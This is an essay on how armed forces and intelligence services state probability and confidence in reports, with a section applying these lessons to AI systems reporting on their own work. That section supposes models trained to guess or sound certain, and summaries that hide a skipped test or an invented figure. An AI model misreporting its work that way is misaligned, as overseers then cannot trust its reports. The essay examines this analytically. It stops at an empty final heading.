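# How militaries train junior officers to voice uncertainty in reports, and lessons for AI systems that report on themselves

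## Probability, confidence and calibration in a report

Military reports often concern things the sender has not seen or cannot know, such as what an enemy will do next. Armed forces and intelligence services have therefore developed conventions for stating how certain a report's claims are. Some conventions fix the meaning of words such as "likely". Others are scales for rating the evidence or the person who supplied it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem, because AI systems report on their own work and the people who rely on those reports need to know how far to trust them.

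### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a lieutenant's platoon is watching a bridge. At dusk one of her scouts radios that he has seen two armored vehicles on the road to the bridge and heard engines behind them. Nobody else has seen anything. The lieutenant suspects that an enemy company will try to cross that night, and she has to tell her battalion.

New Marine officers learn a report format called SALUTE at The Basic School in Virginia. Its card in the U.S. Marine Corps' *TBS Smart Pack Ver 3* has lines for size, activity, location, unit, time, equipment and remarks, but none for how sure the sender is. The card for evacuating casualties does allow for some uncertainty, with a code for "possible enemy" at the pickup site alongside codes for no enemy and for enemy troops. If a lieutenant wants battalion to know that her SALUTE report rests on one man's glimpse in bad light, she has to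 think of that herself and put it under remarks.

The U.S. Marine Corps student handout *Intelligence/Road to War* warns that nothing close to absolute certainty is possible in war and that platoon commanders have a stake in the quality of what they send up. But it also teaches that a platoon commander can work out the enemy's most likely course of action from minor observations. It defines intelligence as information that someone has evaluated, and the lieutenant mostly sends information that no one has evaluated yet. The people who evaluate it are at a higher headquarters and did not see the road, so they have little chance of recovering whatever she leaves out about the scout and the light.

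She can be unsure about three different things in her report. One is the probability of the event. For example, she might put the chance that the company will cross tonight at 60 percent.

Intelligence services use "confidence" to mean how good the basis for a probability estimate is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give examples in which probability and confidence vary independently. The chance that a card drawn from a shuffled deck is black is one in two, that it is a diamond one in four, and that it is an ace one in thirteen. These probabilities differ widely, but the reasoning behind them is equally sound. The same probability can also rest on very different amounts of knowledge. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning an election may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it.

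Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence further into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold, and how far the judgment would shift with more investigation. The last of these probably matters most to a battalion commander. If a drone could settle the question in twenty minutes, the lieutenant's estimate of 60 percent is a reason to launch it before moving troops.

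In one of their cases, from 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons program. But his analysts could not find the program's other parts, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush, whose policy required an imminent threat, decided not to strike. One could object that the missing parts were themselves evidence, and that Hayden should have lowered his probability instead. The objection has some force at the extremes, since someone who says 99 percent has left almost no room for error, which is hard to reconcile with low confidence. The distinction between probability and confidence is much easier to keep around 60 percent.

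Military reporting has long used a two-character source rating, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The two are separate because a scout with a good record can still mistake a truck for an armored vehicle at dusk, and a known liar may be right. The scout's report might rate a B-3, meaning a usually reliable source and a possibly true claim. This rating covers only one input to the officer's judgment, whereas confidence covers the whole basis for it, which may include other sources, the terrain and what the enemy did last week.

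With all of this included, the message could read, "One usually reliable scout saw two armored vehicles heading for the bridge at 1840. The sighting is unconfirmed. We judge with low confidence that a crossing tonight is somewhat more likely than not." This takes a few seconds longer to send than "enemy moving on the bridge".

### Sherman Kent's table

Readers may take a word such as "likely" to mean different odds than the writer intended. The standard example comes from Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates. In March 1951 the Board wrote in an estimate that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to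 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then went round the Board. The lowest figure any member had been thinking of was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had agreed on the wording and not on the judgment. (The phrase stayed slippery: in a survey in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, only about half of the respondents came within ten points of the commonest reading.)

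Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but saw that the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them anyway. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five levels of probability.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
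| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

There are small gaps between the ranges (none covers 15 percent, for instance), and Kent left them in place. He kept "possible" off the scale. Writers were to use it, without an adjective, only for something important whose odds they could not estimate. "Serious possibility" broke that rule, whatever the Board had meant by it.

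The table existed by 1957, when a retired intelligence officer printed it in a book, but Kent did not argue for it at length until 1964. By then he had given up on an agreed vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would take no notice of the scheme, however carefully writers followed it. Kent admitted this was true but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

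He had more luck with the military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, later printed his table inside the cover of its estimates, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014). In 1976 the DIA also tried giving each judgment a percentage and a separate letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. Of the 750 readers it asked, 128 replied. Most liked the percentages but few liked the letters, which the DIA dropped that July. American and allied services have since issued their own official tables of probability words.

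Kent also insisted that some sentences need no probability word. In his example, a briefer describes an aerial photograph. The briefer states as fact that there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The briefer then infers that it is a military airfield and, being perhaps 90 percent sure, says "almost certainly". The last statement, that the other side will lengthen the runway, is a guess about a decision it may not have made yet. The lieutenant's report divides in the same way. Her scout saw two vehicles, she infers that they belong to a company, and she forecasts what its commander will do tonight, which he may not have decided yet.

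### Calibration and the Brier score

One report is weak evidence of how good its sender's judgment is. A general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. The usual remedy is to collect many judgments and check whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) uses this method to study nearly 2,000 national security officials. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. People are overconfident when they express more certainty than their record supports, and underconfident when they express less.

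Discrimination is a different skill. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describe it as how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster with good discrimination gives higher probabilities to the events that happen, even if all of those probabilities are somewhat too high or too low.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average, over all the reports, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. A lower score is better.

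If an officer sends ten reports, puts 90 percent on each, and six turn out true, each true report leaves a gap of 0.1, which squares to 0.01. Each false one leaves a gap of 0.9, which squares to 0.81. Six times 0.01 plus four times 0.81 is 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33. If he had said 60 percent each time, the squares would have been 0.16 and 0.36 and the score 0.24. If he had said 50 percent each time, he would have scored 0.25 no matter how many reports were true.

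So he would have done better to profess complete ignorance. In the officials' survey, answers picked at random would have scored 0.335 on average, about the same as his 0.33. Bad luck is unlikely to explain his result. If each of his reports had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, six or fewer out of ten would be true only about one time in eighty. The example is realistic, since when the officials said 90 percent, they were right 57 percent of the time.

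Mandel and Barnes use a standard formula that takes the score apart:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

With six true reports in ten, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The officer's discrimination is zero, because he gave every report the same probability. His calibration error is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.09. That gives 0.24 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.33.

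Saying 60 percent every time would remove the 0.09 and make him perfectly calibrated, but his estimates would be nearly useless because battalion still could not tell which reports to act on. If he had put 80 percent on five of the reports, of which four came true, and 40 percent on the other five, of which two came true, he would also be perfectly calibrated, but his score would be 0.20. The further drop of 0.04 comes entirely from discrimination, which is the part that helps a commander choose between reports.

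The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a person does best, on average, by stating the probability he actually believes. If an officer believes that a report has a 60 percent chance of being true but writes down a probability q, his expected score is 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². This is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.6, so he gains nothing by raising the figure to look decisive or lowering it to protect himself. Seeking a superior's approval doesn't usually give him the same reason to report what he believes.

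### Language models that report on themselves

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or another program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones.

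Training rewards whatever the score measures. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so training on that score pushes a model toward guessing. Graders who prefer firm answers to hedged ones have the same effect. A model can learn to guess this way without any intent to deceive.

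A model's overseer is the person who depends on its output, or a system acting for that person. During a long programming task, a model may run hundreds of commands and write more code than its overseer has time to read. The overseer instead reads the summary at the end, which may state that the bug is gone and the tests pass. This summary is a self-report, the model's own account of what it did, where it fell short and how sure it is. If the model skipped a test or made up a figure, the self-report is the easiest place for the overseer to find out, and in practice often the only one.

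A battalion commander and someone reading an AI system's report on itself both rely on a source that has more information than they do about how shaky a finding is. That source may also gain by hiding the uncertainty. A lieutenant who sounds certain looks decisive and is more likely to get the drone or the artillery, and a model may score higher in training if its text sounds certain. Vagueness can also be rewarded. Kent complained that analysts look for phrases that sound definite but relieve the writer of responsibility. A model that loses points for every false statement could learn to hedge everything, like an officer who always says 50 percent.

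When we say loosely that a model "knows" whether its answer is right, we mean that something in its computation predicts this, which experiments would have to show. The lieutenant remembers the dusk, and her commander can call her back and ask about it. It is therefore an open question whether military methods for drawing out a subordinate's doubts would work on a model, and the answer depends partly on how well they work on officers.

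There is little evidence on junior officers, because researchers have studied analysts, captains, ship's officers and colonels far more than lieutenants. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts, whose managers reviewed each forecast. The 223 national security professionals in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment were in mid-career, at the National War College in Washington. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* surveyed officials from four programs of this kind, which officers normally attend around the time they become colonels. The officials answered questions about world affairs and were not in combat. These findings may not apply to a lieutenant who has one scout, a radio and a few minutes of daylight in which to report.

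## What directives and manuals tell officers to write

Official documents show what a service wants its people to write, but they are weak evidence of what lieutenants report in the field, or even of what their instructors taught them. The documents that cover uncertainty in the most detail are for intelligence analysts, not platoon leaders.

The main American directive is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The directive goes back to a 2004 law. After the September 11 attacks and a badly mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, Congress wanted reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. This history comes from a National Intelligence University paper with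 information up to April 2019, which ODNI (2024) released under a freedom-of-information request.

The directive first appeared in 2007, and a rewritten version followed in 2015. ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the date of the director's latest approval. An amendment requires the head of each agency to ensure that analysts are trained in the standards every year, but it sets no length, syllabus or test. Neither the standards nor the training requirement covers junior officers who work outside intelligence.

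### Seven bands of probability

Analysts who state how likely something is must use terms from one of two sets. Each term in one set is paired with a term in the other, and both stand for the same range of probabilities.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
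| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive's bands meet, so they cover every chance from 1 to 99 percent, while Kent's table left gaps. Kent's "probable" covered roughly 63 to 87 percent, and the directive's covers 55 to 80, so an analyst who gives an attack an 85 percent chance now has to write "highly probable". ODNI strongly discourages mixing the directive's two sets of terms, and analysts who do must add a disclaimer that the terms mean the same thing. Otherwise, a reader who sees "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next may look for a difference.

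"Likely" covers a wide band, and a commander can't tell from it whether the analyst meant 56 percent or 79. This uncertainty has little effect on the Brier score. If the commander reads the word as the band's midpoint, 67.5 percent, he is 11.5 points off in either case, which adds about 0.013 to his expected score. By comparison, overconfidence added 0.09 to the score of the officer who put 90 percent on all ten of his reports. The width of the band matters more when a decision depends on a threshold inside it, for instance if the commander would move his reserve at 70 percent but not at 60.

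Allied tables differ from the American one. NATO's 2016 intelligence procedures have only five bands, with "even chance" running from 40 to 60 percent and "likely" from 60 to 90. Britain's probability yardstick has seven bands with gaps between them, and "likely" runs from 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" from 80 to 90. An 85 percent chance is therefore "very likely" to an American analyst, "highly likely" to a British one and "likely" to a NATO one. They differ more at 42 percent, where the American would write "unlikely", the NATO analyst "even chance" and the British analyst "realistic possibility". The British term is close to "serious possibility", the phrase that led Kent to ask his Board members for numbers.

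### Reasons for doubt, and a rule about sentences

Analysts also have to note what makes them uncertain, such as the age and amount of their information, gaps in it, or the nature of the question. They should explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, name the signs that would make them more or less sure. At the bridge, the lieutenant is unsure partly because only one man saw the vehicles, in bad light, and more vehicles on the road would be a sign to watch for. But some of her uncertainty is about what the enemy intends, and if the enemy commander has not yet decided whether to cross, no scout can resolve it. Battalion needs to know which kind of uncertainty it faces before it sends a drone.

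The directive's strictest rule on confidence levels is that analysts must never put one, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. The lieutenant's message, "We judge with low confidence that a crossing tonight is somewhat more likely than not", breaks this rule. The phrase "somewhat more likely than not" is also missing from the table.

This rule arose because senior readers complained that sentences containing both a probability and a confidence level were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the two be stated separately in the president's daily briefing and in products from the National Intelligence Council. According to the university's paper from ODNI, he promised that this would become the standard everywhere. It did in 2015, but the confusion continued.

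### The Army's rewording

The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (ATP 2-33.4, 2020) passes these rules on to junior and midgrade analysts, its main audience. Its appendix on standards follows the directive closely, often word for word, and prints the same table. The manual is stricter than the directive about confidence. Directive 203 makes the labels "low", "moderate" and "high" optional, but Army analysts must give one when they brief, and the manual treats a judgment as incomplete without both a probability and a confidence level.

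The directive requires analysts to note the causes of their uncertainty, but the Army's paragraphs on uncertainty don't. Army analysts still have to describe their sources, state key assumptions and name signs that would change the judgment, so a conscientious analyst will cover most of those causes anyway. But an analyst could comply fully with the paragraphs on uncertainty by writing "likely" and "low confidence" without giving a reason for either. A commander given only those words can't tell whether to send a drone to gather more information or wait for the enemy to decide what to do.

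Paragraph C-13 contains an odder change. Under the directive, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". In the Army manual, they "should include difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". The directive forbids playing safe by leaving out hard questions, but the manual gives playing safe as the reason to include them. That advice doesn't work, since every hard judgment an analyst adds is one more chance to be wrong.

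Most likely, an editor turned a negative sentence into a positive one and did not notice that the meaning had changed. The manual makes other small wording changes nearby, such as replacing the directive's "boilerplate language" with "reused or unoriginal language". The practical harm is probably small, because readers of either version will gather that they should take on hard questions. The manual also gets the point right in its appendix on cognitive bias, which instructs analysts to do their best with limited information and not to withhold intelligence because it is inconclusive. Still, the manual omits the directive's clearest acknowledgment that analysts may avoid a question to protect themselves, and its readers are the people most likely to need it.

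The standards also bind Army analysts only loosely. The manual describes techniques without prescribing them, and it presents ODNI's standards as "guidelines and goals". In *The Limits of Intuition*, published in War on the Rocks, Major James Kwoun, an Army officer then at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), complains that the Army had not adopted the standards at all. He blames a belief that they suit strategic headquarters and are too slow for a battalion. He also cites the Pentagon's inspector general, who reported in December 2018 that uniformed analysts at the combatant commands were less proficient than civilians at applying them.

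Kwoun responds to the objection about speed by saying that DIA analysts follow the standards even in one-paragraph alerts. But those alerts describe new developments without assessing what will happen next, and the rules on uncertainty are most demanding for forecasts. His evidence for battalions and brigades is a set of hypothetical scenarios. These make it plausible that the standards would help a tactical unit, but they can't show that the extra sentences are worth the time.

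### Low, moderate and high confidence

Directive 203 contains no criteria for the three confidence levels. The U.S. Army does have some, which come to roughly this:

| | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and gaps | No assumption that everything hangs on, no critical gap | Possibly critical assumptions fill gaps | Key assumptions fill critical gaps |
| Evidence | Consistent, from varied and independent sources | Mostly supportive and credible, but short on quality or corroboration | Fragmented, uncorroborated, questionable or seriously inconsistent |
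| Chance of deception | Low | Moderate | High |
| Other explanations | Reporting does not fit a plausible alternative | Reporting leaves one open | Reporting supports one |

The manual adds that a high-confidence judgment is still not a fact and may be wrong.

The criteria are joined by "and/or" and have no weights, so a judgment can meet some criteria for one level and some for another. The scout's sighting is uncorroborated, which points to low confidence, but nothing contradicts it, and the enemy is unlikely to have staged a deception for a scout he doesn't know is there. "Low" is still the sensible label. The manual reserves high confidence for analysts who have worked with "high rigor", which it breaks down into eight kinds of action, and it counts reliance on a single type of source as low rigor. High rigor can include spending "political capital" to reach outside experts, which a platoon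 leader with a radio and a few minutes of daylight will not do.

A more serious problem, which Michael Hayden's judgment on the Syrian reactor raised, is that most of these criteria are also reasons to change the probability. The university paper from ODNI makes the same complaint with two forecasts about an imaginary war. According to the paper, it is plausible to write that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia and then express moderate confidence, but nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then express low confidence.

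Agencies have also disagreed about what confidence levels measure. Most adopted the same three labels and put source quality first. Some also counted the number and nature of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Cardillo's 2013 guidance described confidence as conviction in a judgment, based mainly on trust in the sources. These criteria are narrower than the Army's list. If an excellent source addressed a very hard question, one agency could therefore assign "high" confidence and another "moderate".

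Many analysts seem to avoid the choice. The paper mentions that they apparently default to "moderate" for most products, but it gives no count. If this is right, the label carries little information, like a probability from an officer who says 60 percent every time. The paper suggests four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing.

Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes using confidence to set how far an estimate moves from a base rate toward the analyst's own probability. The base rate is how often such events happen in comparable cases, and the analyst forms a separate probability from the details of this case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vehicles seen on that road are followed by a crossing the same night 30 percent of the time, and that the lieutenant's own probability is 80 percent. Low confidence might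 move her estimate a quarter of the way, to about 43 percent, and high confidence three quarters of the way, to about 68 percent.

This would mostly prevent judgments like "almost certainly, low confidence", because weak evidence would keep the estimate near the base rate. But the reader would get only a single probability and couldn't tell whether a drone flight might change it.

### Source ratings and report forms

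The Army manual also has a table for rating sources and their information, the two-character scale used to rate the scout's report B-3. The usual wording is as follows.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
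| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgment, although they look like the bottom marks. A villager who has never talked to the platoon before is an F, but he may be truthful. An officer who reads F as "worse than E" will ignore him. "Improbable" is also confusing, because it means 20 to 45 percent in the directive's probability table but has no percentage in the source rating.

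A rating of 1 normally requires confirmation from an independent source, and the U.S. Army warns analysts against mistaking a repeated report for confirmation, an error called circular reporting. Suppose battalion passes the scout's sighting to brigade, and brigade includes it, slightly reworded, in an evening summary. The lieutenant reads the summary and thinks someone else has seen the vehicles. She raises her rating from B-3 to B-1, although nobody has looked at the road again. The manual's remedy is to trace each report to its original source as far as possible.

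Directive 203 instead has analysts describe their sources in words. They can mention a source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, as well as the age of the information and the chance of deception. A rating like "B-3" is quicker to send and easier to sort by, but a description like "a scout with a clear view of the road, in failing light" includes the reason for the doubt.

The forms that junior officers fill in, such as the Marines' SALUTE card, leave little room to express uncertainty. First Lieutenant Christopher Counihan describes a better model, a log for battalion intelligence staffs, in the Army quarterly Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin (2020). The log has separate columns for the time of the report and the time of the activity, so that readers don't mistake an old sighting for a new one. The "activity" column contains only known information and a note on how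 accurate the report is. Interpretation goes in the last column, which is for the analyst's comments.

In one of Counihan's sample entries, a cavalry troop reports three tracked vehicles moving north, with the comment that they are "assessed to be" a tank platoon. The entry separates the sighting from the inference, but the commander still can't tell how sure the analyst is, since "assessed" can mean anything from a fair guess to near certainty.

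### Putting the conclusion first

Army officers also learn to put the bottom line up front (BLUF). The 2020 edition of AR 25-50, the Army's regulation on correspondence, requires this and the active voice. Under a similar rule in Directive 203, analysis should open with a clear main message. This order helps because a commander with forty messages may read only the top of each.

But combined with the rule about sentences, this rule can cause summaries to omit the confidence level. If a report opens with a forecast and its probability word, the confidence level has to go in a later sentence. A staff officer who copies only the opening sentence into a summary then passes on "likely" and drops "low confidence".

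The obvious remedy is to state the confidence level and the reason for it in the second sentence. The Army manual goes further for long-term assessments. In a chapter reprinted by the Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin, it says analysts may include gaps and assumptions in the "bottom line" statement itself. A conclusion-first format can therefore include caveats when its designers plan for them. Unfortunately, the chapter also has a note that intelligence personnel should not use it to develop standards for tactical units, which have the least time to develop their own.

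Some analysts think the problem goes beyond sentence order. In *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay from the Office of Naval Intelligence, Edmondson argues that digital systems which reward speed and legibility gradually make restraint harder to sustain. He says this rarely shows up as an immediate error, so nobody is prompted to correct it. His account of the incentives is plausible, but only experiments on readers can show how often they miss a caveat below the top line.

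### What the courses teach

Armed forces publish their manuals more readily than their grading sheets, so there is little public information about what instructors reward. One of the better sources is an article in the Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin by James Reed, Andrew Howerton and Phillip Johnson, who taught at the Army's career course for military intelligence captains. They write that a soldier may have learned at school to write a one-paragraph assessment of an incoming report, and that the unit then has to teach longer ones.

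One model paragraph is set in a fictional country with three armed groups, where a new kind of bomb has been placed under vehicles. The analyst considers which group is most likely responsible, who has made similar attacks, where those attacks happened, and how attackers have targeted civilians before. The analyst concludes that a group called the BFB is "most likely" using the bomb, because it has long experience with explosives, and is "likely" doing so to hit trucking companies that won't pay extortion money.

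The paragraph gives its reasons, which many reports don't. But it falls well short of the standards in the Army's manual, published a few months earlier. "Most likely" is not in the table, and with three suspects the most likely one might have a probability of only 40 percent. According to War on the Rocks, the DIA requires absolute terms such as "likely" instead of relative ones such as "more likely". The paragraph also omits a confidence level, any discussion of the other two groups, and any sign that would change the judgment.

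The three instructors also want every assessment to end with a prediction. Their example is that units which see an Orlan-10 drone overhead can expect indirect fire within 20 to 30 minutes. The example has no probability word, and a soldier deciding whether to take cover may not need one, because taking cover takes little effort. The same sentence would be a poor basis for moving a battalion. We can't tell from one magazine article how these instructors of captains grade in class, but they were willing to print this prediction as a good example.

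Other training material separates facts from guesses better. In the same issue, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Gellman describes a drill called "See, Think, Wonder", in which analysts look at a picture of a T-72 tank in a defensive position. They see one tank, think there are more because the enemy's doctrine doesn't have a tank defend alone, and wonder where the others are and whether they will attack. The drill teaches analysts to notice when they are making an inference and to identify what they don't know, but not how to express how strong the inference is.

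Gellman also suspects, though he offers no data, that junior analysts admit ignorance more easily than senior ones, who fear for their credibility and "fake it until they make it". If he is right, training lieutenants to admit doubt partly means not discouraging it later in their careers.

In War on the Rocks, Kwoun proposes changing what instructors grade. During mock briefings, they would ask trainees to explain the confidence level behind an assessment and grade how well the trainees understand the parts of their argument. This needs no equipment and little extra time. His need to propose it suggests that Army courses were not doing it routinely.

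### Rewriting a patrol report

Suppose a lieutenant's first draft is "Enemy company moving on the bridge, will cross tonight." Battalion headquarters can't tell whether somebody counted a company or she inferred one.

She begins with the scout's sighting and keeps its rating of B-3. She has to cut the word "company" from this part because he saw only two vehicles.

Then she works out her judgment, which has two uncertain steps. Say she is 75 percent sure that the vehicles belong to a company, and thinks a company there would have an 80 percent chance of crossing tonight. The chance that a company is there and crosses tonight is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent, which is "likely" in the directive's table. She could also add the figure in parentheses, which the directive doesn't forbid, so that battalion wouldn't have to guess where in the band her estimate falls.

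The calculation also shows that the forecast depends most on the assumption that the two vehicles belong to a company. If they are only a patrol, there is no company to cross and the forecast fails. She should therefore state the assumption and name a patrol as the main alternative. A patrol would be less likely if more vehicles appeared on the road and more likely if the road were empty.

Her confidence is low, and she gives the reason in a separate sentence from the forecast. Finally she moves the conclusion to the top, with the confidence level and her request straight after it:

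> An enemy company will likely cross the bridge tonight. Our confidence is low, because only one scout has seen anything and the light was poor. We request a drone over the road. At 1840 the scout saw two armored vehicles on the road to the bridge and heard engines behind them (B-3). We assume that they lead a company. The main alternative is a two-vehicle patrol. More vehicles before 2100 would make a company more likely, and an empty road would make it less likely.

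This is about eighty words, or half a minute on the radio, which is a long time under fire. She could instead send "Company likely to cross tonight. Low confidence: one scout, two vehicles, bad light." That is only four words longer than her first draft and still states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. It leaves out the patrol, the assumption and the signs to watch for, but battalion can call back and ask about those, which it would have had little reason to do after the first draft.

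## Experiments on how readers understand the wording

An official table defines what an analyst means by "likely", but the commander who reads the word may never have seen the table. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people to convert the official words and ratings into numbers to test whether readers understand them as intended. Some of the older studies used intelligence officers, while the larger recent experiments mostly used members of the public.

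### The CIA survey

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They matched 41 expressions to odds from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of people came within ten points of the most common answer. This test is fairly generous, because two readers who take a word to mean 60 percent and 80 percent can still count as agreeing.

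| Expression | Analysts: commonest answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers: commonest answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80% | 80 | 81% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Might | 50 | 66% | 50 | 59% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |

Participants largely agreed on what the plain probability words meant, but not on "possibly", "might" or "believe". Only 55 percent of analysts agreed on "believe". Where analysts and policy officers differed, the policy officers usually gave the lower number, so they read the judgments as slightly less certain than the analysts meant them.

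The survey's consensus on "likely" was 60 to 80 percent, close to the 55 to 80 that Directive 203 later assigned to it. The match is worse for "unlikely", which most people in the survey took to mean between 10 and 30 percent, while the directive's band runs from 20 to 45. An analyst who follows the directive and writes "unlikely" for a 40 percent chance will probably mislead a reader who hasn't seen the table.

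Wark ran the survey informally and worried that supervisors' attitudes or collusion within offices might have affected the answers. People who dislike putting numbers on words may also have thrown the questionnaire away. Still, of the 303 people who returned it, only one thought that none of the expressions could be matched to a number.

### Thirty-seven captains and the source rating

The two-character source rating, such as the B-3 given to the lieutenant's scout, has had a more thorough test. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) studied Army captains who had nearly finished the career course for military intelligence officers. Forty-nine officers came to both sessions, two weeks apart, and Samet excluded 12 of them, about a quarter, because their answers were incoherent. The results for the remaining 37 therefore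 probably make the scale look better than it is.

The captains first took a quiz on the field manual's definitions and got 64 percent of the missing words right. Those who had used the scale before the course scored 71 percent, and the rest scored 55 percent. Samet then had them reread the manual's section on ratings and let them consult it during the main tasks, so forgetting the definitions can't explain much of the results that followed.

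In one task, the captains were given two reports that named different camps as the enemy's next target, and had to decide which attack was more likely. One report always had the better rating for its source and the other had the better rating for its information, as with A-3 and C-1. Each captain judged 100 such pairs. They chose the report with the better-rated information 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

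In another task, a computer fault had erased one of a report's two ratings, and the captains had to estimate the missing one. The manual treated the two ratings as independent, so the letter should not help predict the number. Ten captains answered on that basis and gave each of the six possible ratings the same probability. The other 27, or 73 percent, expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2 and so on. In a questionnaire at the end, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

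Samet thought these captains had a point. If an officer knows only who sent a report, the sender's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true. The two ratings can differ only when the officer has other evidence, such as a second source or an implausible detail.

The captains also assigned a probability to each combination of ratings. On average, each step down in number lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points, and each step down in letter lowered it by about 7, so A-3 and C-2 both came out at 74 percent. The scout's B-3 came out at 67 percent, which is "likely" in the directive's table, though "possibly true" sounds less probable.

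Individual captains' answers varied widely around these averages. They ranged from 40 to 80 percent for "possibly true" shown without a source rating, and the range was the same for "fairly reliable". The lieutenant might therefore send up a rating that she means as roughly even odds, and an intelligence officer might read it as a strong lead.

The captains agreed much more closely on how to rank the 25 combinations. Samet compared the rankings from each pair of captains, and the correlation averaged 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Each captain was also fairly consistent from one session to the next. So the scale is useful for deciding which of two reports to believe, but poor for communicating how much to believe either.

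More than 80 percent of the captains blamed any problems on officers who could not apply the scale correctly, while Samet blamed the scale itself. Two earlier Army studies that he describes give some support to both views.

Baker, McKendry and Mace studied spot reports, the short messages that units send about what they have just seen, during an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the ratings that officers did give, 74 percent were B-2, which means that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. In 87 percent of the ratings, the letter was paired with its matching number (A-1, B-2, C-3 and so on), so a reader who saw the letter could usually guess the number. Most of the reports may have deserved a B-2, but officers who wrote it out of habit would have produced the same pattern.

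In the follow-up, Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course rate reports and compared their ratings with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school on about one in seven source ratings and 49 percent of information ratings. The researchers then gave them a flow chart that broke the decision into simple questions, but the ratings did not improve. This is worrying because Samet's captains relied most on the number, which rates the information, and officers in training could not assign it consistently.

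Samet proposed replacing both characters with one figure, the probability that the report is true, and keeping each source's track record on file separately. Of his captains, 21 liked having a single scale and 16 did not. He admitted that officers might not be able to produce accurate probabilities, but hoped that training with feedback would help. A single figure would also hide the reason for the doubt, so battalion would still need a few words of explanation.

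### Why a table elsewhere in the document helps little

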